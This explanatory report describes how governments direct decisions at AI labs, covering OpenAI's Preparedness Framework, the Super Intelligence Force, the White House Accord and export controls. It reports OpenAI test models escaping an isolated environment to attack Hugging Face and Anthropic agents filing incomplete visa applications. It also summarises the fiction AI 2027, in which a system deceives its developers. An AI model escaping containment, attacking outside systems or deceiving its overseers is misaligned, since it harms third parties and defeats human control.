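# How governments direct the internal decisions of private AI labs

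## Who oversees AI labs, and which decisions they try to direct

Government direction of AI labs means public officials influencing or controlling decisions that the companies would otherwise make alone: whether to train a model, who may use it, when to put it on sale and what to report when something goes wrong. In this field, a lab is a private company that trains frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American labs. Until 2026, companies in the United States made these decisions almost entirely on their own, subject to the laws that apply to any business.

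Oversight bodies are public bodies outside a lab that try to influence or control its decisions. What they can achieve depends on which decision they want to change and on the force of the instruction they can give. In spring 2026, for example, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House had no specific legal authority and relied on Anthropic's willingness to comply. That November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to make it change its business practices, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta could rely on state law but needed a judge to agree.

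### From training run to incident report

Training produces a model by feeding data through a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and gradually changing them until the network performs well. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. Some of those tasks involve running code or using the internet, so a model can do damage before any customer uses it. Testing carries the same risk. In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested in an isolated environment found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. One of the two had not been released to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

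Suppose a project lead at OpenAI has authority over a new model's training, internal use or release. OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a qualitatively new kind of threat and also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The framework doesn't include a general go/no-go decision for starting a training run, so the project lead and the executives who allocate computing capacity seem to make that decision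 in ordinary cases.

In 2026, OpenAI's safety requirements began to constrain decisions to enlarge a training run by giving it more computing power or more tasks. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. The article also covers the company's plan to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, so the division of roles in the 2025 text may change.

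By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, though OpenAI called that standard an aspiration. The company nonetheless requires some form of approved safety case for each research task in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions as well as answering questions, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report on OpenAI's system for stopping models centrally.

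Once the model works, staff start to use it in the lab's own work, including AI research, before or without its release. Outsiders see little of this internal use. The 2025 framework covers some of it, including significant agents that only staff use. It also requires a model at the High level for cyberattacks to have protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests (checks on whether the model acts as its developers intend) and close monitoring.

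An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For each model that the framework covers, OpenAI staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. It then judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group.

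The board oversees the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board safety committee, a group of the lab's directors who oversee safety. It became an independent oversight committee, with Zico Kolter as chair, under plans announced in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse the chief executive's decisions. A government official who wants to change a decision at OpenAI therefore has at least two people to persuade besides the project lead: the chief executive, who makes the decision, and the committee chair, who can bring it before the board.

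Evaluation also determines which of the lab's own rules apply later. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks, making it the first model the company had put at that level, and the designation triggered stronger safeguards. A lower test result would have led to fewer restrictions. An oversight body that disagrees with a lab about a release may find that they actually disagree about a test result.

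Release means making a model available to customers or the public, either in full or only to selected users. Labs often begin with a small group. OpenAI counts this as a possible safeguard, since the company can choose trustworthy users and watch for abuse before admitting more. Later changes can amount to new releases. Publishing the weights, for example, lets anyone run a copy outside the company's control. OpenAI's framework calls for a new review if a change makes the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. A lab's internal rules thus depend partly on what other labs do, which is one argument for a public body that can bind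 all of them.

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safely below the danger thresholds. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose its directors. A revision in April 2026 allows the trust to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). These powers let the trust check the company's reasoning but not stop a release. Anthropic also states that it can pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require a pause.

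The last decision is what to report when something goes wrong, to whom and how soon. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. During testing between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, an episode mentioned in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In October, federal officials were still considering whether to require labs to report incidents to the government.

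### The kinds of oversight body

An executive task force is a group of officials whom a president or prime minister appoints to coordinate policy. President Trump announced one, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, told CNBC that outside auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, MeriTalk reported. Such a task force can move quickly and speak with the president's backing, but it relies on other agencies for legal authority. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

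Technical evaluators test models and report what they find. The main evaluator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. A lab may delay a release because of their findings, and another agency may draw on them when issuing an order, but the evaluators normally cannot block a release themselves. CAISI's legal basis was weak enough in spring 2026 that two members of Congress introduced a bill to authorise it formally.

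Private evaluators do similar work, though they are not oversight bodies. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four such firms: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the agreements give them access to unreleased models, source code and training data. OpenAI linked this access to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. These firms may learn more about a model than any public official does, but they cannot compel the company to act on what they learn.

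Regulators with statutory powers can demand information, investigate, and impose or seek penalties. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission these powers over makers of general-purpose AI models, and also lets it have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, including AI, though Congress did not design its powers for decisions about training runs.

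Attorneys general enforce the law through the courts. In October, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and in November he sued. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports his claims that the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and that its training and testing are a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. He wants the court to issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something, make OpenAI surrender profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the injunctions would probably matter more than the penalties. No court had ruled on the claims when he filed them, and OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over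 a problem that every major lab has identified.

Legislative committees have less power than their highly visible hearings suggest. A committee of the US Congress can invite executives, send letters and, under its chamber's rules, issue subpoenas for testimony and documents. If a witness refuses, the committee can ask the full chamber to hold the witness in contempt, which may lead to prosecution. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a congressional subpoena must serve a valid legislative purpose, so a committee may gather facts for a possible law but may not act as a prosecutor.

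A congressional committee cannot order a lab to postpone a release. Congress can bind people outside it only if both chambers pass a bill and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), when it struck down a provision that let one chamber alone cancel an executive decision. A committee can, however, put a lab's choices on the record. In spring 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent letters demanding answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others about staff with ties to China who had access to AI systems. A lab that ignores such a letter faces no penalty unless a subpoena follows.

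### Request, condition and order

A request is an instruction from government that the lab may lawfully refuse. An order is backed by law and carries a penalty for refusal. A condition, which falls between the two, is a term that officials attach to something the lab wants, such as a contract or an approval.

Alder, an invented lab, plans to release a model on 1 March, and officials want it to wait 30 days. If an official phones to ask for the delay, Alder can release on 1 March anyway without breaking the law. The defence ministry could instead offer a contract that forbids general release before 31 March. Alder can decline the contract and keep its date, but if it signs and then releases early, it is in breach and may lose the business. If a regulator with the necessary statutory power orders the delay in writing, releasing on 1 March is unlawful and exposes Alder to a fine. Alder can challenge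 the order in court, but it will usually have to wait in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order.

The wording of an instruction doesn't reliably show where it falls on this scale. Under the AI Act, the European Commission "requests" that a company restrict or withdraw a model, but it can fine a company that doesn't comply, so the request works as an order. Clayton said of the visa applications that "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations repair their systems. Despite the firm wording, that was a request unless it was backed by a legal penalty. In 2026 the US government issued an order over Anthropic's Fable 5 and a request over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

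### Why a lab may find it hard to refuse

A lab is less free to refuse a government's request when that government is also its customer, licensing authority or investigator. Transformer observed that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House over Mythos, but doing so risked worsening an already poor relationship. The administration had designated the company a supply chain risk, meaning a security hazard for government work. At the same time, it was reportedly preparing guidance that would let agencies adopt Mythos, and National Security Agency staff were testing it. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. The government was therefore asking partly as a buyer concerned about its own supply. It could also turn to Anthropic's rivals, since Google had just agreed to let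 the Pentagon use its models on classified work, on terms that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thinks private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that bear on national security, but he criticized the White House for having no thresholds for when to intervene. That criticism seems right, and without a stated standard, the lab cannot know what would satisfy the officials. A request does have the advantage of speed, which has some value when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

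Licences and investigations create similar pressure. A lab that needs an export licence, which is permission from the Commerce Department to give controlled technology to foreign persons or destinations, has reason to avoid displeasing the department on unrelated matters. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so a lab that rebuffs the task force also rebuffs the head of an agency that can investigate it. Cooperating can also hurt a lab. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, and according to International Business Times UK, that count came from information OpenAI gave his office.

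## Setting up an oversight body: members, mandate and votes

A government that wants to direct labs regularly, rather than through occasional calls from officials, needs a standing body. Whoever sets it up must decide who its members are, whether lab staff can vote, and whether the body gives advice or makes decisions. These choices can largely determine the outcome before anyone examines a model.

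### Seats, votes and conflicts of interest

Officials answer to elected leaders and can read classified intelligence, but few of them have trained a model. Lab staff have that experience, but they often hold shares in the company whose release is under discussion. One compromise is to let lab staff present test results and answer questions, then leave before the vote. The body still gets most of their knowledge, though its members may misread a technical result once nobody is there to correct them.

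American law adds a reason to keep outsiders from voting. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a committee that advises the government generally needs a public charter, a balanced membership and open meetings. Committees made up entirely of federal officials are exempt. In *In re Cheney* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders could take part in a president's committee without ending the exemption, as long as they had no vote or veto. A president who gives a lab executive a vote therefore has to meet openness requirements that would not apply if the executive were only invited to speak.

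The power to dismiss members matters as much as the power to choose them. Members whom a president can dismiss at will are unlikely to delay a release he wants. Fixed terms protect members who give unwelcome answers, but also those who turn out to be careless or too close to the industry.

A government can set up an advisory body with little more than an announcement and some staff, but a body that makes binding decisions needs a statute or the lab's agreement. Advisers can start work within days of an incident, which is probably why governments tend to begin with them. However, a lab that dislikes the advice can wait to see whether anyone with legal power acts on it.

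The effect of a required majority depends on what happens when a motion fails. Suppose a committee of six officials and four executives from Alder, the invented lab, must decide on a release Alder has planned. If stopping the release takes seven votes, the four executives can prevent a stop by voting together. If going ahead takes seven votes, they need at least three officials to vote with them. A high threshold for going ahead suits a step that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. It suits small updates poorly, because any four members could hold up routine work for reasons unconnected with safety.

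Federal criminal law covers some conflicts of interest. It bars officials, including most temporary advisers, from working on particular matters that affect their own finances, unless they obtain a waiver or an exemption applies. An official with shares in a lab can sell them or step aside from decisions about that lab. Stepping aside is easier to arrange, but if the two members who understand model testing both step aside, the rest must vote without their expertise. Rules on shareholdings also don't cover conflicts that come with an official's job. A defence official may want a model for his own department, and a trade official may want American labs to win foreign customers.

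### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force takes its name from President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its chair, Jay Clayton, ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, before he became director of national intelligence. The three vice chairs are Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

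None of the named members is a lab executive. Two people from outside government take part as "external participants": Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar. The label may reflect the *Cheney* ruling, under which including outsiders without votes does not turn a group of officials into an advisory committee that must hold open meetings.

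The industry still has influence on the Force, even though the labs have been kept out. Sacks will lead the Force's study of AI risks, Clayton told CNBC in an interview summarised in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The White House granted Sacks ethics waivers in 2025 so that he could work on AI and cryptocurrency policy despite his investments. Kupor was managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, before he joined the government. Such people know the business well, and a task force without them might be slow to understand what labs tell it, but they are an awkward choice to judge whether the industry needs firmer rules.

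Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force had adopted its charter by mid-October. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the main means of managing risk. The charter directs the group to review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, recommend improvements that rely on existing authorities, and consider whether labs should have a legal duty to report such incidents. Its report to Trump must cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation, as Hindustan Times noted.

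At their first meeting, on 15 October, the members formally established the group for 120 days. That period ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from the meeting, or on 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement on 4 October. The White House account of the meeting supports the later date. The mandate can be extended, or an agency can take over the work.

The Force divided its work among three committees. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response. It is to develop ways for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Kupor leads the committee on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a separate working group on the White House Accord.

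None of this gives the Force the power to issue orders to private companies. A president can coordinate the agencies under him, but he cannot give a new group legal powers over companies that neither he nor those agencies possess. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that the announcement did not give the group any specific authority or oversight duties. The Force's legal origin is also unclear. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces it to an executive order of 29 September, whereas STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) describes the same order as telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If the Force rests only on an announcement and a charter, this president or the next can end it as easily as it was created.

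Its members do hold powers in their own jobs, and Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Attorney General Todd Blanche has since created a Justice Department task force through a memorandum dated 13 October and announced on 5 November. It brings together the FBI and the department's criminal, civil, antitrust and national security divisions, among others, and serves as the department's main contact with the Force. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists protecting American AI technology against misuse among the task force's purposes, with foreign states and criminal organisations as named targets. The task force also covers fraud and other unlawful conduct by companies, so a lab could be the victim or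 the defendant in a case.

Labs therefore have reason to take the Force seriously even though it cannot fine them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". However, members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. If a lab refused to report an incident, officials would still have to find a statute that it had broken.

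### Security officials and civilian testers

Before the Force existed, agencies were competing over who should evaluate frontier models. President Biden had divided the work in an October 2024 national security memorandum. The civilian AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, was to be the labs' main point of contact for voluntary testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was to build the capacity to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

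Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, gave the NSA a more central role in this system. Under the order's voluntary framework, labs give government agencies and chosen private partners access to covered frontier models for 30 days before release. The NSA defines which models are covered, according to Breaking Defense (2026). If it draws the definition narrowly, a model may reach the public without this early testing, even if civilian testers think it is dangerous.

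The NSA is well qualified to judge a model's hacking ability. Its staff attack and defend computer systems, and they can compare a model with secret techniques that civilian testers have never seen. They are less obviously suited to testing for biological risks, or for whether a model deceives its developers. The agency could also use a model that is good at hacking, so it has a reason besides public safety to want early access, and it rarely publishes what it finds. CAISI can speak more openly with outside scientists and foreign partners, but it has less access to secrets, and its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American business.

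In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the Force's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The Force's leadership favours the security side. An intelligence chief chairs it, a Pentagon official runs the committee on incident reports, and none of its four leaders comes from Commerce. Civilian testers may keep their role, but they will have to argue for it to people whose own agencies have an interest in the outcome.

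The dispute creates practical problems for a lab. If the NSA and CAISI each ask Alder for 30 days with a model, Alder may not know whether the periods run together or one after the other. It may also send its best staff to the agency it expects to be easier to satisfy. One reason to keep both testers is that they can catch each other's mistakes. For that to work, somebody must have the authority to set a common timetable and decide what happens when their results conflict.

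### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days before he announced the Force, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the one-page document, the companies build four layers of control themselves, and the government sets up no public body. Business Standard described the four layers in detail.

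The innermost layer is technical and operational controls. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and tries to stop them breaking into other systems. An internal team checks whether the controls work and makes sure staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and is responsible for making sure the company acts on them.

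The Accord is a request that the companies have accepted. It carries no penalties, and any of them could withdraw. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", and its text leaves room for later laws or regulations.

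For two months it had no public timetable either. On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in xAI's place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
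| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models entering other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make a failure easier to notice, since a reporter can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor and should get a yes or no. The order of the steps is odd, though, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in December may have no agreed test to apply. The wording is weakest on the board meeting, which the companies only "will aim to" hold. If they hold it on time, the Force will have about 12 days left to use the results in its own report.

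Each company chooses its auditor, and the Accord provides neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. Companies also pay the firms that audit their finances, but after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board in 2002 to supervise those firms through inspections and discipline. AI auditors have no such supervisor. An AI auditor might approve weak controls despite the risk to its reputation, because being too demanding could lose it the client sooner.

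The independence of board members is uncertain for a similar reason. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who frustrate him, including those on a safety committee meant to check him. An outside director may still resist, resign or complain publicly. But without a rule that protects committee members from removal, their independence depends a good deal on his restraint.

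### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI had a board safety committee before it signed the Accord, and two state attorneys general had already secured legal commitments about the committee's powers. They had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities. In 2025 the company wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could have opposed the change in court, but they negotiated terms instead. That October, Jennings published the terms in a statement of no objection, and Bonta published them in a memorandum of understanding.

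Under those agreements, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that appoints the company's directors. The committee oversees safety and security in the development and release of models. It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

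The agreements deal with conflicts of interest mainly through the committee's chair. The chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receive the same safety information as its directors, so he can follow their discussions without sharing their responsibility for the business. But the committee's three other members sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect.

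Under Delaware law, a board committee decides by a majority of the members present unless the company's own rules differ. With all four members present, three would have to agree to stop a release, so a two-two split would let it go ahead. A lab that wanted a more cautious committee could instead require the committee's approval for major releases.

Even so, this committee has a clearer power to stop a release than the Force or CAISI has. Outsiders cannot tell how readily it uses that power, and Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. Stopping a release also cannot prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack. The committee can require safeguards during development too, but to do that in time, its members need to hear about a risky test before it starts.

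### A joint committee in fiction

None of the American arrangements of 2026 gives officials and lab executives votes on the same committee. The best-known description of such a committee is in *AI 2027* (2025), a work of fiction written as a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In the scenario, a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4, an AI system at an invented lab called OpenBrain, may be working against its developers. The US government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain and creating an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but back down after the company's employees protest.

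The committee must decide whether staff should keep using Agent-4 for AI research. Worried researchers present suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes six to four to continue, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it votes to slow down and investigate, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 has been deceiving them.

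The scenario shows why the voting rule deserves attention, though it isn't evidence of how a real committee would behave. The vote to continue using the system was six to four, so two members changing their minds would have reversed the result. Requiring seven votes to continue would have stopped the system's use even if every member had voted the same way. Company leaders also vote on a product whose success they need, and letting them speak but not vote would address that problem. The officials would still rely on the company's staff for nearly everything they know about the product unless they had their own testers.

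In the branch where the committee slows down, some members fear that a fellow member could secretly gain control of the company's AI systems and use them to take power. They push for a rule that puts the systems under the control of the whole committee. A body that directs a very powerful technology may therefore need protection against its own members, which ordinary rules on shareholdings and recusal do not provide.

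### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had an oversight committee far stronger than any that now deals with AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. Leaders of the two chambers appointed the members, and no one from the commission had a seat.

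The committee's main strength was its right to information. The Act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities, so members did not have to learn of a problem from the press and then demand documents. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's work on atomic energy. The committee also had its own expert staff with access to nuclear secrets. Most other members of Congress lacked that access and tended to follow the committee's lead.

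The committee could also write legislation and send it to both chambers, which was unusual for a joint committee, and all bills mainly about atomic energy went through it. Under the 1954 Act, certain contracts and international agreements had to go to the committee 30 days before they took effect, unless it waived the delay. It could not formally command the commission, but commissioners who ignored it risked losing funding or legal authority in the next bill. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom* (1963), judged it probably the most powerful congressional committee in American history.

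The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sometimes used its power to promote nuclear technology. In 1949 most members of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the scientists who advised them, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, lobbied President Truman to go ahead, which he did in January 1950. The committee later supported the spread of civilian nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, named after committee members Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson, limited what the industry would have to pay after a reactor accident. Supporters argued that no company would build reactors without the limit. Critics thought the committee had come to promote the technology it was supposed to oversee.

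That charge is fairly convincing. The members had built their careers and expertise around atomic energy, and other politicians depended on them for information. Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to correct them. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the same agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

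The Super Intelligence Force has a similar double purpose without the same legal powers. Clayton is supposed to address the risks of AI while keeping the United States ahead, and he has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Those aims can conflict when a safety measure takes time. The joint committee's right to information still seems worth copying, because it might have made the members much better overseers if they had been less committed to nuclear power. Congress did copy it for the intelligence agencies, and Clayton must keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the agencies' activities. Extending the duty to private labs such as OpenAI would be a bigger step than imposing it on the Atomic Energy Commission, which was a government agency. Congress would have to pass a law that bound the labs directly.

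## Finding a legal power to stop, delay or change a lab's decision

The Super Intelligence Force can ask a lab to wait, but if the lab refuses, an agency has to find a statute that covers the decision. Congress wrote none of the main American statutes that might apply with AI models in mind, while the European Union has a law that explicitly covers them. Each power belongs to a particular office, depends on a particular finding and carries its own penalty. An official who gets one of these wrong may lose in court or find that the power doesn't cover the decision that caused concern.

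### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. A company normally finds out whether it must apply by checking a public list for its product and destination. BIS can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a named item now needs a licence. The company then breaks the law if it exports the item without one, though its competitors may remain free to sell something similar.

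In June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter about its Fable and Mythos models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The letter required a licence rather than imposing a ban, but it covered every foreign person in the world. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American customers at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

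The letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under that rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. Suppose Alder, the invented lab, employs a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, and the weights of its new model are controlled technology. When she opens the weights file, this counts as an export to Canada. If that export needs a licence, Alder must get one before she can open the file.

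It is much less clear that a customer who types a question into a model receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the customer sees only an answer, never the weights, source code or network design. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

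Commerce could argue that a customer can extract a good deal from a model's answers alone, for example through distillation, which uses a huge number of those answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese labs doing this. The comparison with object code weakens the argument, since BIS does not treat the mere possibility of reverse engineering as a release. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that individual answers count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary for making a controlled item. That could cover an answer explaining how to build a particular weapon component, but it fits badly with a letter that named two whole models and no such items.

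BIS's past opinions also count against it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not count remote use of cloud software as an export. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. The law firm also mentions the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that some members of Congress think the bureau lacks that power, though legislators sometimes write a bill just to remove doubt.

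One of the letter's two legal grounds was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that such a risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knows of no precedent for using the rule to cover every foreign person in every country. Used this way, the rule would require a licence for a hospital in Norway because of the risk that the models would reach Russian military intelligence.

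The other ground is section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits AI better, and it lists notice to a single company as an example of an interim control. However, it applies to technologies that several agencies have identified through a process that includes public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. He may be right about the letter, but his answer doesn't establish when the agencies identified these models, or models in general, as an emerging technology. Commerce listed AI as a candidate when it began the process in 2018, and its lawyers would probably start their argument with that listing.

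Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The authority seems stronger for model weights, because a file of weights is the working technology and sending it abroad looks like an ordinary export. The government's case is weak for remote access, which is how most of a lab's customers use its models.

The penalties are severe enough that few companies would risk disobeying. A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without a criminal trial and take away a company's right to export.

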